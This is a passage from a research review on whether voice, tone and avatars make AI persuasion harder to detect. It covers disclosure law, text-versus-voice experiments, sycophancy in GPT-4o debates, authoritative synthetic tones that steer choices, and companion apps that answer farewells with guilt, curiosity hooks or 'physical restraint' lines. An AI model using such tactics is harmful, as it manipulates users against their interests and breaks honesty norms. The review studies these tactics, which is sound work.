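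Organisations that use AI to create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, and a similar rule covers AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that content already in circulation does not have to be marked retroactively. FEDIL's *AI Act Update* puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is unlikely to deter fraudsters who clone a relative's voice, so the rules mostly affect legitimate businesses.

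An organisation that uses AI to infer people's emotions from their voices or faces has to tell them it is doing so. This duty becomes more relevant as interfaces get richer, and it could apply to a sales assistant that listens for doubt and adjusts its sales pitch. According to interpersonal deception theory, voice and video help a manipulator by allowing this kind of adjustment.

None of this would have helped the people choosing books, because they already knew they were talking to an AI. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI does not require disclosing who pays for its recommendations. Consumer law's separate rules against disguised advertising would be a more natural basis for requiring a chatbot to disclose that a hotel pays it commission. Article 5 of the AI Act also prohibits some manipulative AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and an overpriced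 hotel room would be unlikely to meet that threshold.

Since labels did so little in their experiment, Salvi and colleagues propose measures that don't rely on users noticing the steering. Companies could be required to keep the system that makes recommendations separate from their commercial goals, let independent auditors inspect the chatbot's instructions, or stop it from using certain techniques. A ban on disparaging unsponsored products, for example, would apply equally to voice and text assistants. Enforcing it in speech would mean checking recordings as well as transcripts, because an assistant can disparage a product by tone alone.

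## Experiments with persuasive AI in voice and avatar form

In Salvi and colleagues' study of typed chat, 22.3% of the people who dealt with a persuasive AI bookseller reported any bias. Experiments with spoken AI rarely give a comparable figure, because most measure whether people changed their minds or choices, not whether they noticed any persuasion. A few record whether people recognised a sales attempt or what they heard in the voice.

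### Selling by text and by voice

*Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 450 people used one of three virtual assistants that promoted a brand. One used text, one used voice, and one used voice with a written history of the conversation on screen. The researchers expected voice to weaken persuasion knowledge by making the assistant seem human and by taking up attention that people could have used to recognise the sales pitch.

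The results supported neither expectation. People found the text assistant more human than the voice assistants, whether or not the voice assistant came with the written history, and those who found their assistant more human liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy. Speaking did take more mental effort than typing, but people who made more effort showed more persuasion knowledge.

Overall, though, people recognised the assistant's selling intent to the same extent in text and voice, according to *Persuasive agents*, a doctoral thesis that covers the experiment (Ischen, 2022). They also liked the brand equally and were equally likely to consider buying it. Ischen describes the indirect effects, such as the one through effort, as small.

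Voice can increase persuasion knowledge through effort without increasing it overall, because effort is only one part of the sum:

total effect of voice = direct effect + (effect of voice on effort × link between effort and persuasion knowledge)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that speaking adds 0.5 points of effort on a rating scale, and that each point of effort goes with 0.2 points more persuasion knowledge. Effort then adds 0.1 points to persuasion knowledge. If a spoken recommendation also seems less like an advertisement, and this lowers persuasion knowledge by 0.1 points, the total effect of speaking is zero.

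It is also unclear whether effort increased persuasion knowledge. The researchers decided who used voice, but they didn't control how hard people concentrated. People who realised the assistant was selling something might then have listened more carefully, which would produce the same correlation. The experiment is better evidence that voice has no large effect in either direction than that it helps people notice persuasion.

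According to persuasion knowledge theory, a demanding conversation leaves people less able to spot tactics. Ischen proposes that the extra effort made people engage more with what they heard. Both could be true at different levels of demand, since a quiet exchange with a shopping assistant might hold someone's attention, while a conversation in heavy traffic would exhaust it. Speech doesn't always take more effort than text, though. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, cite an experiment by Rzepka and colleagues in which people searching for information found speech less effortful.

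People remembered more of the branded content when they had read it. This helps the advertiser, but travellers also need to remember those details to compare two hotels after the conversation.

### Better voices and mixed results

The experiment used voices from 2022, so it provides limited evidence about current assistants. Ischen suggests that speech sometimes makes it more obvious that an assistant is a machine, and a flat or badly stressed voice would do this more than a good one.

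*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), by an overlapping team, tested a voice that used stress and intonation to emphasise the new or important part of a sentence, as a person would. With 212 participants, this voice was more persuasive than text because it seemed more human and its recommendations felt more personal. Both experiments therefore suggest that seeming human helps an assistant sell. Their results differ on whether text or voice seems more human, possibly because the quality of the speech differed. Current voice models are much better than those of 2022, so the later result is probably the better guide to how persuasive they are. The later experiment doesn't show whether listeners were less aware of the sales pitch than readers were.

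Other comparisons also gave conflicting results. Voorveld and Araujo, in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, had 180 people consider scenarios in which an assistant recommended something. Recommendations on a screen were the most persuasive, and those from a smart speaker raised the most concern about security. In a general knowledge quiz run by Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, however, people changed their answers to agree with an assistant more often when it had a human voice than when it used text. The African Marketing Confederation, a trade body, describes a series of experiments in which people were more likely to follow recommendations for cakes, food blenders and beer when they came as computer-generated audio rather than text.

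Leschanowsky and colleagues had 343 people in Britain read or listen to an imaginary voice app's request for permission to use their data, as often as they liked. The least intrusive requests asked for little data and promised to delete it after the interaction. The most intrusive asked for items such as credit card details or medical history, to be shared worldwide and kept for ten years. People were less willing to accept moderately intrusive requests when they were spoken than when they were written. For the least and most intrusive requests, the difference was not reliable after correction for multiple tests.

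People were more reluctant when the AI spoke, but they weren't clearly better at judging its requests. They distinguished the three levels well in both media and rated spoken requests no more intrusive than written ones. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in response bias than in discrimination, as in many of the lie-detection experiments. One participant said that the AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all". A better voice might remove that discomfort and the caution that came with it.

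### Ten-minute conversations about feminism

Most of these experiments used short recommendations. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied longer spoken conversations about feminism. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Some participants then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, with an average of just over ten, and either side could interrupt. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead. Everyone then answered the question again.

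The researchers told the AI to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. In the table below, a negative shift is a move toward "not far enough" relative to the control group. The remaining columns show the share of conversations in which the AI introduced new evidence or examples, engaged with the user's own reasons, or was sycophantic, meaning that it protected the user's feelings so much that it effectively left their view unchallenged.

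| Position given to the AI | Shift in opinion | New evidence | Engaged with user's reasons | Sycophantic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 84.8% | 87.4% |
| None | −0.37 | 73% | 74.4% | 98.2% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 51.8% | 86.9% |

All three shifts were statistically reliable. The largest came when GPT-4o argued for the side it already leaned towards, and people who initially disagreed with that position moved more than those who agreed with it. When the AI had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more often, and it engaged with the reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed with it. Frantzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's built-in leanings, but acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for that position may be harder to find.

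The shift of −0.37 occurred even though nobody had told the AI to steer opinions. This makes the steering harder to detect, because a user who looked for a hidden sponsor would find none. The user's opinion moves whether or not this counts as manipulation, which depends on whether manipulation requires an intention.

### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

People's ratings of how persuasive the AI was did not reflect how much it had changed their views. The ratings were similar in all three groups, but the average shift toward "not far enough" was more than twice as large when the AI had that position as when it had none.

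People in sycophantic conversations rated the AI 1.70 points more persuasive, and also felt more positive and more in agreement with it. But Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. They call this a "conversational poker face", meaning that the AI stays friendly even when its arguments are weak. If they are right, users who try to judge afterwards whether a conversation influenced them may mainly be judging how agreeable it was.

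The evidence that sycophancy makes no difference to opinions is limited. The coefficient was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44, which includes effects as large as the whole shift in the group whose AI had no position. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, which left few for comparison. The researchers observed sycophancy instead of assigning it, so people who received less of it may also have differed in other ways.

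Frantzi and colleagues didn't include a text version, so their experiment can't show whether voice made the AI more or less persuasive. They also didn't test whether people noticed manipulation. A person who rates an AI as persuasive may not think it manipulated them, because fair arguments can also persuade. The experiment used GPT-4o, which has since been retired.

A smaller experiment with a newer model includes both media. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued against people's views on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". In the audio version, 24 people spoke with the AI over four turns and could see a transcript during the conversation. Their beliefs moved further toward the AI's side than those of a control group that discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002).

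GPT-5 was also persuasive in text, but Moore and colleagues tested each version against the control conversations and did not report a test of audio against text. The published totals imply that the control group had only nine people. The audio group could also read the words, so the experiment shows that AI can persuade people in a conversation that includes speech, but it did not test speech alone.

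### Influence through tone and pace

A voice can also favour one option while the words stay neutral. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, using synthetic female speech in Mandarin. Their 36 participants, aged about 23 on average, shopped and answered factual questions on a website that played spoken information. The researchers gave some passages an authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain tone, at normal or exaggerated strength, and used a neutral voice as the baseline.

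An authoritative tone had the largest effect on choices. In the shopping task, people chose the targeted product 2.9% of the time with a neutral voice, 35.3% with an authoritative one, and 61.7% when the authority was exaggerated. In the factual task, an authoritative tone raised the share choosing the targeted answer, which was false, from 22.7% to 77.3%. The reported increase of 2,027.6% for shopping is so large partly because the starting figure was tiny, since one choice out of 34 would be 2.9%. With so few participants, the exact sizes are unreliable, but a rise of more than 50 percentage points in both tasks is hard to dismiss as noise.

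Other tones sometimes backfired. In the factual task, when the aim was to make people trust a claim, an urgent voice lowered average trust from 4.78 to 3.85 on a seven-point scale, and a friendly voice lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant said that overly friendly voices resembled sales pitches. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, because the tone had become recognisable as a tactic. People might therefore notice manipulation more easily if an assistant gushed about the first hotel in Paris than if it recommended the hotel with calm authority.

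Moore and colleagues analysed typed debates and found that messages relying more on authority tended to be less persuasive. The result is only just significant in their own sample of 32, but they found the same pattern in 750 earlier debates. People may recognise a written appeal to experts as a tactic more easily than they recognise a deep, steady voice as one. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the two side by side.

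It is less clear whether Zhang and colleagues' listeners noticed the manipulation than whether it affected their choices. At the debriefing, they identified the tone correctly 76.1% of the time. Authority was the hardest to recognise, at 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tone can sway people even if they can generally identify it, and also state that the manipulations often escaped conscious detection. But they didn't ask during the tasks whether anyone felt steered, and naming a tone when a researcher asks about it is much easier than noticing manipulation unprompted. Many participants said in interviews that tone had affected their decisions, though by then they were listening to recordings of their own sessions and answering questions about the voice.

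Research on human speakers shows more directly that noticing a vocal tactic doesn't always weaken it. *How the voice persuades* (2020) describes four experiments in which people tried to persuade others by changing how they spoke. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the speakers became louder and varied their volume more, which made them seem more confident. Listeners could tell that the speakers were trying to persuade them but were persuaded anyway, and the effort made the speakers seem more sincere.

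It may be reasonable to treat conviction in a person's voice as a sign of sincerity, since someone who speaks with conviction about a product probably does believe in it. An AI's apparent conviction is a setting that its operator chose, so making the same inference about an AI is a mistake that is new to synthetic speech. The experiments with human speakers can't show whether listeners still make it when they know the voice is synthetic.

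### One word spoken faster

Leschanowsky and colleagues tried a much subtler manipulation. In a second experiment, 594 people heard a fitness app's permission request that ended "Please choose Decline or Accept". For some of them, the synthetic voice said one of these words 20% faster than normal. The researchers expected people to favour the slower word because it would stand out more, so speeding up "Decline" would increase acceptance and speeding up "Accept" would reduce it.

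| Share who accepted | Low intrusiveness | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both words at normal speed | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| "Decline" faster | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| "Accept" faster | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% |

Acceptance did not follow that pattern, and none of the differences within a level of intrusiveness was statistically reliable. When the researchers combined the two altered versions, people who heard either one had about 1.5 times the odds of accepting (p = 0.047). They combined the groups after seeing that both versions seemed to increase acceptance, so the result is weak evidence. They suggest that when the two words are unbalanced, people accept out of habit.

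If the effect is real, listeners gave no sign of noticing it. On average, they rated how much the speed of the two words influenced their decision at 3.16 out of 7, with no reliable difference between those who heard an altered word and those who heard normal speech. The normal-speech group therefore attributed some influence to a manipulation that hadn't taken place. The altered-speech groups expressed no more regret about their choice than the normal-speech group.

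The researchers chose the 20% increase because listeners in a pretest could hear it more reliably than a smaller one when they compared clips directly, but real users have no normal version to compare with. Leschanowsky and colleagues also cite work by Dubiel and colleagues in which the realism of a synthetic voice affected people's decisions, often without their noticing.

Both experiments changed only the sound, so a user who read a transcript would find nothing wrong with "Please choose Decline or Accept". Someone would have to compare the audio to find an unbalanced delivery.

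### Avatars and video

There is less evidence about faces. *Future You* divided 92 people among a control group and text, voice and avatar versions of an AI playing the user's future self. The avatar produced the largest gain in how vividly people imagined their future selves, but the differences between the three versions were not significant. People's ratings of how persuasive, realistic and engaging the conversation was predicted its effects better than whether the AI had a face.

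The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The AI was also meant to help users, and they knew who it was playing. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that adding a face greatly strengthens an AI's influence, but it provides little evidence about whether a face makes a hidden aim harder to notice.

A larger study tested political video, though without AI or conversation. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, showed 7,609 Americans a selection of 72 short clips, transcripts of those clips, or neither. People were more likely to believe an event really happened when they saw it on video, as the realism heuristic predicts. But video changed their attitudes and intentions only slightly more than the transcripts did.

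The small effect on attitudes is the more relevant result for an avatar that recommends a hotel, because the avatar gives an opinion rather than depicting an event. Tavus's test of Griffin measured whether people thought they had met a human, so it doesn't show whether they followed its advice.

### How fast each medium supplies arguments

One argument that richer media should make AI less persuasive starts from the finding that AI persuades largely by supplying information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The most persuasive models tended to be those whose replies contained the most factual claims. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

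If an AI persuades mostly through the claims it makes, a medium that delivers claims faster should have more influence in the same amount of time. The conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* averaged 1,310 words, counting both sides, over 10.37 minutes, or about 126 words a minute. A text chatbot can display that many words in seconds, and a person reading silently at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute could finish them in five and a half minutes.

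Speech can't easily convey as much information as text. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite research suggesting that people remember spoken information best at around 180 words a minute. An assistant that talked much faster would be harder to follow, and if it talked for five minutes without a pause, the listener would probably stop paying attention.

The comparison isn't quite fair to voice, however. Users generally speak faster than they type, so a spoken conversation leaves more time for the AI to talk. People also skim long replies. The relevant measure is how many claims a person takes in, and a listener who can't skip ahead might take in more from a short reply than a reader does from a long one.

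Frantzi and colleagues' results only partly fit the argument. The AI introduced evidence most often when it argued "not far enough", and that group's opinions moved furthest. But opinions shifted by almost the same amount in the "too far" group and the group with no assigned position, even though the AI introduced evidence in 88% of the former's conversations and 73% of the latter's. The coding recorded whether the AI offered any evidence, not how many claims it made, so the results can't confirm or rule out the argument. The spoken conversations still changed people's minds, so a lower rate of claims doesn't make voice safe.

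A large number of claims might also make deception easier to notice in text, since each false claim gives the reader another chance to catch one. If a reader had an independent 5% chance of spotting each false statement, they would have a 40% chance of catching at least one out of ten, and a 72% chance out of 25. This advantage no longer applies when the claims are true but one-sided.

### Teaching people to recognise spoken persuasion

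Researchers have developed training modules that teach users of voice assistants about the assistants' human-like features, how these can persuade people, and what users can do about it. The researchers report that people who took the training understood persuasion by assistants better, were more aware of it and became better at recognising attempts. They also came to see the assistants as less human.

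That last change could be useful in itself. In the 2022 comparison and its successor, assistants that seemed more human sold their brands better, so a user who thinks of the voice as software might be less receptive to its pitch. The training would then help people resist persuasion even when they didn't notice it. Ischen recommends a similar but simpler measure, telling users both that their partner isn't human and that the conversation is meant to persuade them.

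However, training could make people suspicious of honest assistants, so researchers who test it should record false alarms as well as correct detections. They would also need some assistants that manipulate only through words and some that do so only through tone, because training people to spot flattery and one-sided descriptions may not help them notice when a confident tone is influencing them.

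## Voice, attachment and companion apps over weeks of use

Most experiments on spoken persuasion last a few minutes, but many people talk to the same chatbot for months. Over that time they can become emotionally attached to it, which may make them slower to question its motives. If speaking to an AI creates more attachment than typing to it, voice could make manipulation harder to notice, and a short experiment would miss this effect.

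### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything they liked. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day and got daily reminders, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later paper on the trial.

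Emotional support accounted for 43.1% of conversations in the group assigned personal topics, 9.6% in the group that could talk about anything, and almost none in the group assigned non-personal topics.

The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (roughly, compulsive) use of it. Emotional dependence is the closest of these to attachment. None of them measures whether people notice manipulation.

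In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were less emotionally dependent than text users after adjusting for how long each person had used the chatbot, with regression coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. Voice users were also slightly less lonely. These differences were small and did not hold for everyone. With longer daily use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

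The revised version from October 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, instead reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

### Why adjusting for time can mislead

The revised result is the better estimate of voice's effect. Random assignment makes the text and voice groups similar at the start, so any later difference between them comes from the modality or from chance. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, and the modality affects that. Text and voice users who spent the same amount of time may therefore be different kinds of people.

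An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of each group is lonely, and that lonely people talk for two minutes longer each day and score one point higher on dependence than the others. Suppose also that voice adds two minutes a day for everyone but does not affect dependence.

| | Text | Voice | Dependence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not lonely | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 1 |
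| Lonely | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | 2 |

Average dependence is 1.5 in both the text and voice groups, so the simple comparison correctly shows no effect. But among people who talked for seven minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, and the voice users score one point lower on dependence. A regression that adjusts for minutes gives voice a coefficient of −1, which makes voice appear to protect people from dependence when it has no effect.

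Adjusting for time can also hide a real effect. If voice made people dependent by keeping them talking longer, comparing people with equal talking time would not show the harm the researchers were looking for.

The result was not significant, but the trial could have missed a small effect of voice. If the three modality groups were about equal in size, each had about 327 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two of them, or a somewhat smaller one if the analysis took account of people's scores at the start. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of voice on dependence after a month of short daily chats. It is much weaker evidence about someone who has chosen to spend an hour a day with a companion for a year.

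### Heavy use and loneliness

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes doesn't show that heavy use caused them. Fang herself warned against inferring causation in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, noting that the trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

Loneliness and chatbot use may well reinforce each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research by Folk and Dunn in which people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use social chatbots more, and those who used them more felt more isolated four months later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people and found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The analysis included the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the follow-up, counting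 their use as zero, so it was not limited to those who liked their companion enough to stay. But participants chose for themselves whether to use a companion, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group that played word games instead of using a companion chatbot. Both groups spent at least ten minutes a day on their activity for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. However, its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which would be unexpected if the chatbot had begun to replace people.

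Both trials therefore suggest that talking to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, on a researcher's instructions, has little effect on most people within a month. Attachment strong enough to affect judgement probably occurs mainly among people who seek out much longer conversations, and a trial that assigns everyone the same short task will include few of them.

### People who choose to speak

Data from real use seem at first to contradict the trial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 classifiers to detect emotional cues in 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. These cues included users seeking support or expressing affection, and ChatGPT using pet names. Most of the cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones.

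The most likely explanation is that people chose voice or text to suit the conversation. Someone who needs help with a spreadsheet will usually type, and someone who wants company may prefer to talk. That could produce a large gap even if voice made nobody more emotional.

The counting method may also have widened the gap, because voice conversations could score higher just by having more exchanges. The classifiers normally checked each message and marked a conversation as containing a cue if any message did. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce more false positives in long conversations. If each exchange had a 1% chance of triggering a classifier, it would mark 10% of conversations with ten exchanges and 33% of those with forty.

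A comparison of ChatGPT's two voice modes also found little evidence that a more lifelike voice draws out more emotion. Standard Voice Mode read a language model's written replies aloud, while Advanced Voice Mode took in and produced sound directly. Emotional cues were slightly more common with Standard mode, but Advanced mode was new at the time, so its users may not have been used to it yet.

For the main part of their analysis, Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with randomly chosen users of the same mode. Heavy users were those who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any one day. Emotional cues were more common among the heavy users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues. Because both groups used voice, the comparison can't show how voice differs from text.

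The researchers also surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Heavy users also reported a little more distress at changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. The survey could have missed many of the most devoted voice users because it appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

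### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Unlike ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave. All of its experiments used text.

Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two coders classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained emotional manipulation. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness service, had none, so companion apps can evidently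 operate without emotional manipulation.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The apps used these tactics after only four exchanges, before users had much time to form a bond.

In three sets of real users' conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. The rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to receive an appeal to stay.

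The researchers tested whether the appeals work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

A separate experiment tested how people judge the same tactics. Its 1,137 participants imagined using a companion app, rather than chatting with one, and each read one of six replies to a farewell, five manipulative and one neutral. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how manipulative the reply was and how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

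| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Hint of something to miss | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Physical restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Demand for an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

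All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. The hint, in which Jessie said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", was the most effective. Readers were no more inclined to abandon or criticise an app that used it than one with a neutral goodbye. The line about emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") kept people less than half as long as the hint did and put many readers off.

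Readers rated all five tactics, including the hint, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have recognised the hint as manipulative to some extent without minding it much. The ratings can't show how many would have noticed unprompted. The people who judged the messages were not the people who stayed to chat, so the two experiments can't show whether those who stayed had noticed anything.

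De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant sent Jessie at least one more message after the manipulative farewell. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Everyone who received the hint expressed curiosity, and only 4.1% reacted negatively. When Jessie described grabbing the user's arm, 32.6% objected, and one asked whether it was a threat, but 43.5% were polite. Some of these people had clearly noticed the pressure but kept replying, out of politeness or to argue.

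After the experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and compared it to controlling former partners. They recognised the tactic from experience of human relationships, without a warning label or briefing. But they were few and self-selected, and people who noticed nothing had no reason to post.

Jessie communicated only by text in these experiments. A voice chatbot could say "You're leaving already?" in a hurt tone and then pause, and the user might feel obliged to fill the silence. Since so many people were polite to a text chatbot, that silence might keep them even longer. But a hurt voice might equally seem absurd or unpleasant and make the tactic more obvious, as an overly friendly voice did for some listeners in the experiments on tone.

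### Does attachment weaken suspicion?

Voice can weaken suspicion through attachment only if it makes people more attached and attachment makes them less suspicious. The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effect of voice on emotional dependence. The large difference in emotional cues between voice and text conversations on ChatGPT doesn't show that voice increases attachment, because people chose which to use.

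There is still little direct evidence on whether attachment makes people less suspicious. In the trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it were also more emotionally dependent on it and had more problematic use. This is consistent with attached users being less wary, but a person can trust a chatbot in general and still notice a sales pitch. The trial also doesn't show whether trust led to dependence or the reverse.

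De Freitas and colleagues came closer to testing this by varying how long people talked before saying goodbye. With 1,160 participants, hinting that the user would miss something by leaving worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. Manipulation evidently doesn't need a long relationship, but ten extra minutes is far too short to build one. The hint works through curiosity, which a stranger can arouse as easily as a friend. An appeal to guilt should depend more on a bond, and they acknowledge that much longer or more intimate relationships might strengthen it.

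Even if attachment did weaken suspicion, voice might add little through this route, because its indirect effect is its effect on attachment multiplied by attachment's effect on suspicion. Suppose that voice raises attachment by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the largest effect the trial could easily have missed, and that each standard deviation of attachment raises c, the reluctance to flag, by 0.5. Voice would then raise c by 0.1, and a user who would otherwise flag 60% of manipulative conversations and 40% of honest ones would flag about 56% and 36%. The 0.5 figure is a guess, but it would have to be very large for a month of short voice chats to matter much. The same guess implies a much bigger drop for someone who is already deeply attached, since two standard deviations of attachment would raise c by 1 and cut the share of manipulative conversations flagged to about 23%.

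Attachment could also help people notice manipulation, because a long-standing user knows how the companion normally behaves and may quickly notice a change. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reacted with something like grief, according to earlier research by De Freitas and co-authors. One of the Reddit commenters, who had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, complained that it was "suddenly possessive". But familiarity would help users notice only manipulation that begins abruptly. If a companion has favoured its operator's products since the first day, its user has no earlier behaviour to compare that with.

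Attachment may instead weaken users' resistance to manipulation without affecting their ability to notice it. An attached user may see that the companion is using guilt but stay because leaving feels unkind. Politeness had this effect on some participants after only 15 minutes with Jessie.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by assigning people to text or voice for several months, having the chatbot steer some of them toward a sponsored product, and letting everyone flag suspicious messages. If attachment mainly makes people trusting, attached users would flag fewer messages whether or not the chatbot was steering them. If it impairs their ability to tell steering from honest advice, the rates at which they flag the two would be closer together. If it mainly weakens resistance, they would flag the sponsored recommendations as often as anyone else but still buy the product.

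## Romance scams: interviews, victims' accounts and a week-long test

A romance scammer poses as a possible partner, builds an emotional bond over weeks or months, and then asks for money. Most romance scammers are still people, although many now use AI to help them write. They communicate with victims almost entirely in text and add a voice or a face only when it suits them, so their methods show how each medium can help a manipulator over a long period.

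The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 23,159 complaints about romance and similar confidence scams in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses rose from $672.0 million in 2024 to $929.3 million in 2025, or about $40,000 per complaint. People aged 60 and over made 44% of the complaints and reported 63% of the losses.

These figures include some scams that aren't romantic, such as calls from a supposed grandchild in distress. They exclude cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI counts separately, at $7.2 billion, although some of those scams start on dating apps. Nearly 60% of people who told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that they had lost money to a romance scam in 2025 said it began on social media, as The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025* reports.

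### From first contact to the last payment

Monica Whitty's research gives the most detailed account of how these relationships develop. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013), she interviewed 20 victims, typically for three to five hours. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had believed the relationship was real but hadn't paid. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (2015) added 200 posts from an online support group and an interview with an officer from Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency.

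The scammer started with an attractive profile and stolen photographs. Women typically met a well-off man, often a widowed army officer or businessman working abroad, while heterosexual men met a much younger woman with little money. Within about two weeks, the scammer declared love and moved the conversation from the dating site to email and instant messaging. Grooming then lasted from a few weeks to more than a year. Victims heard from the scammer morning and evening and confided things they had told nobody else. The scammer cited an extended army posting or an unaffordable plane ticket as the reason they couldn't meet.

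Many scammers first asked for something small, such as a gift, because people who have paid once are more likely to pay again. Others began with an invented crisis. One woman sent more than £90,000 in a weekend after about a month of contact. If a victim refused, the scammer might ask for less or go back to grooming. If the victim paid, the scammer invented more crises until the money ran out or the victim learned the truth, often from the authorities.

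In a newer version, romance-baiting, the scammer offers the victim an investment instead of inventing a crisis. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in such scams in Southeast Asia. Of these 145, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

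Once a victim trusts the supposed partner, the scammers introduce a fake cryptocurrency platform that displays large profits. Victims can often withdraw a little money at first, so a cautious victim who tests the platform may find that it works. The scammers block later withdrawals with invented fees and frozen accounts. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only found targets and won their trust. Senior staff took over to extract the money.

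### Why scammers prefer text

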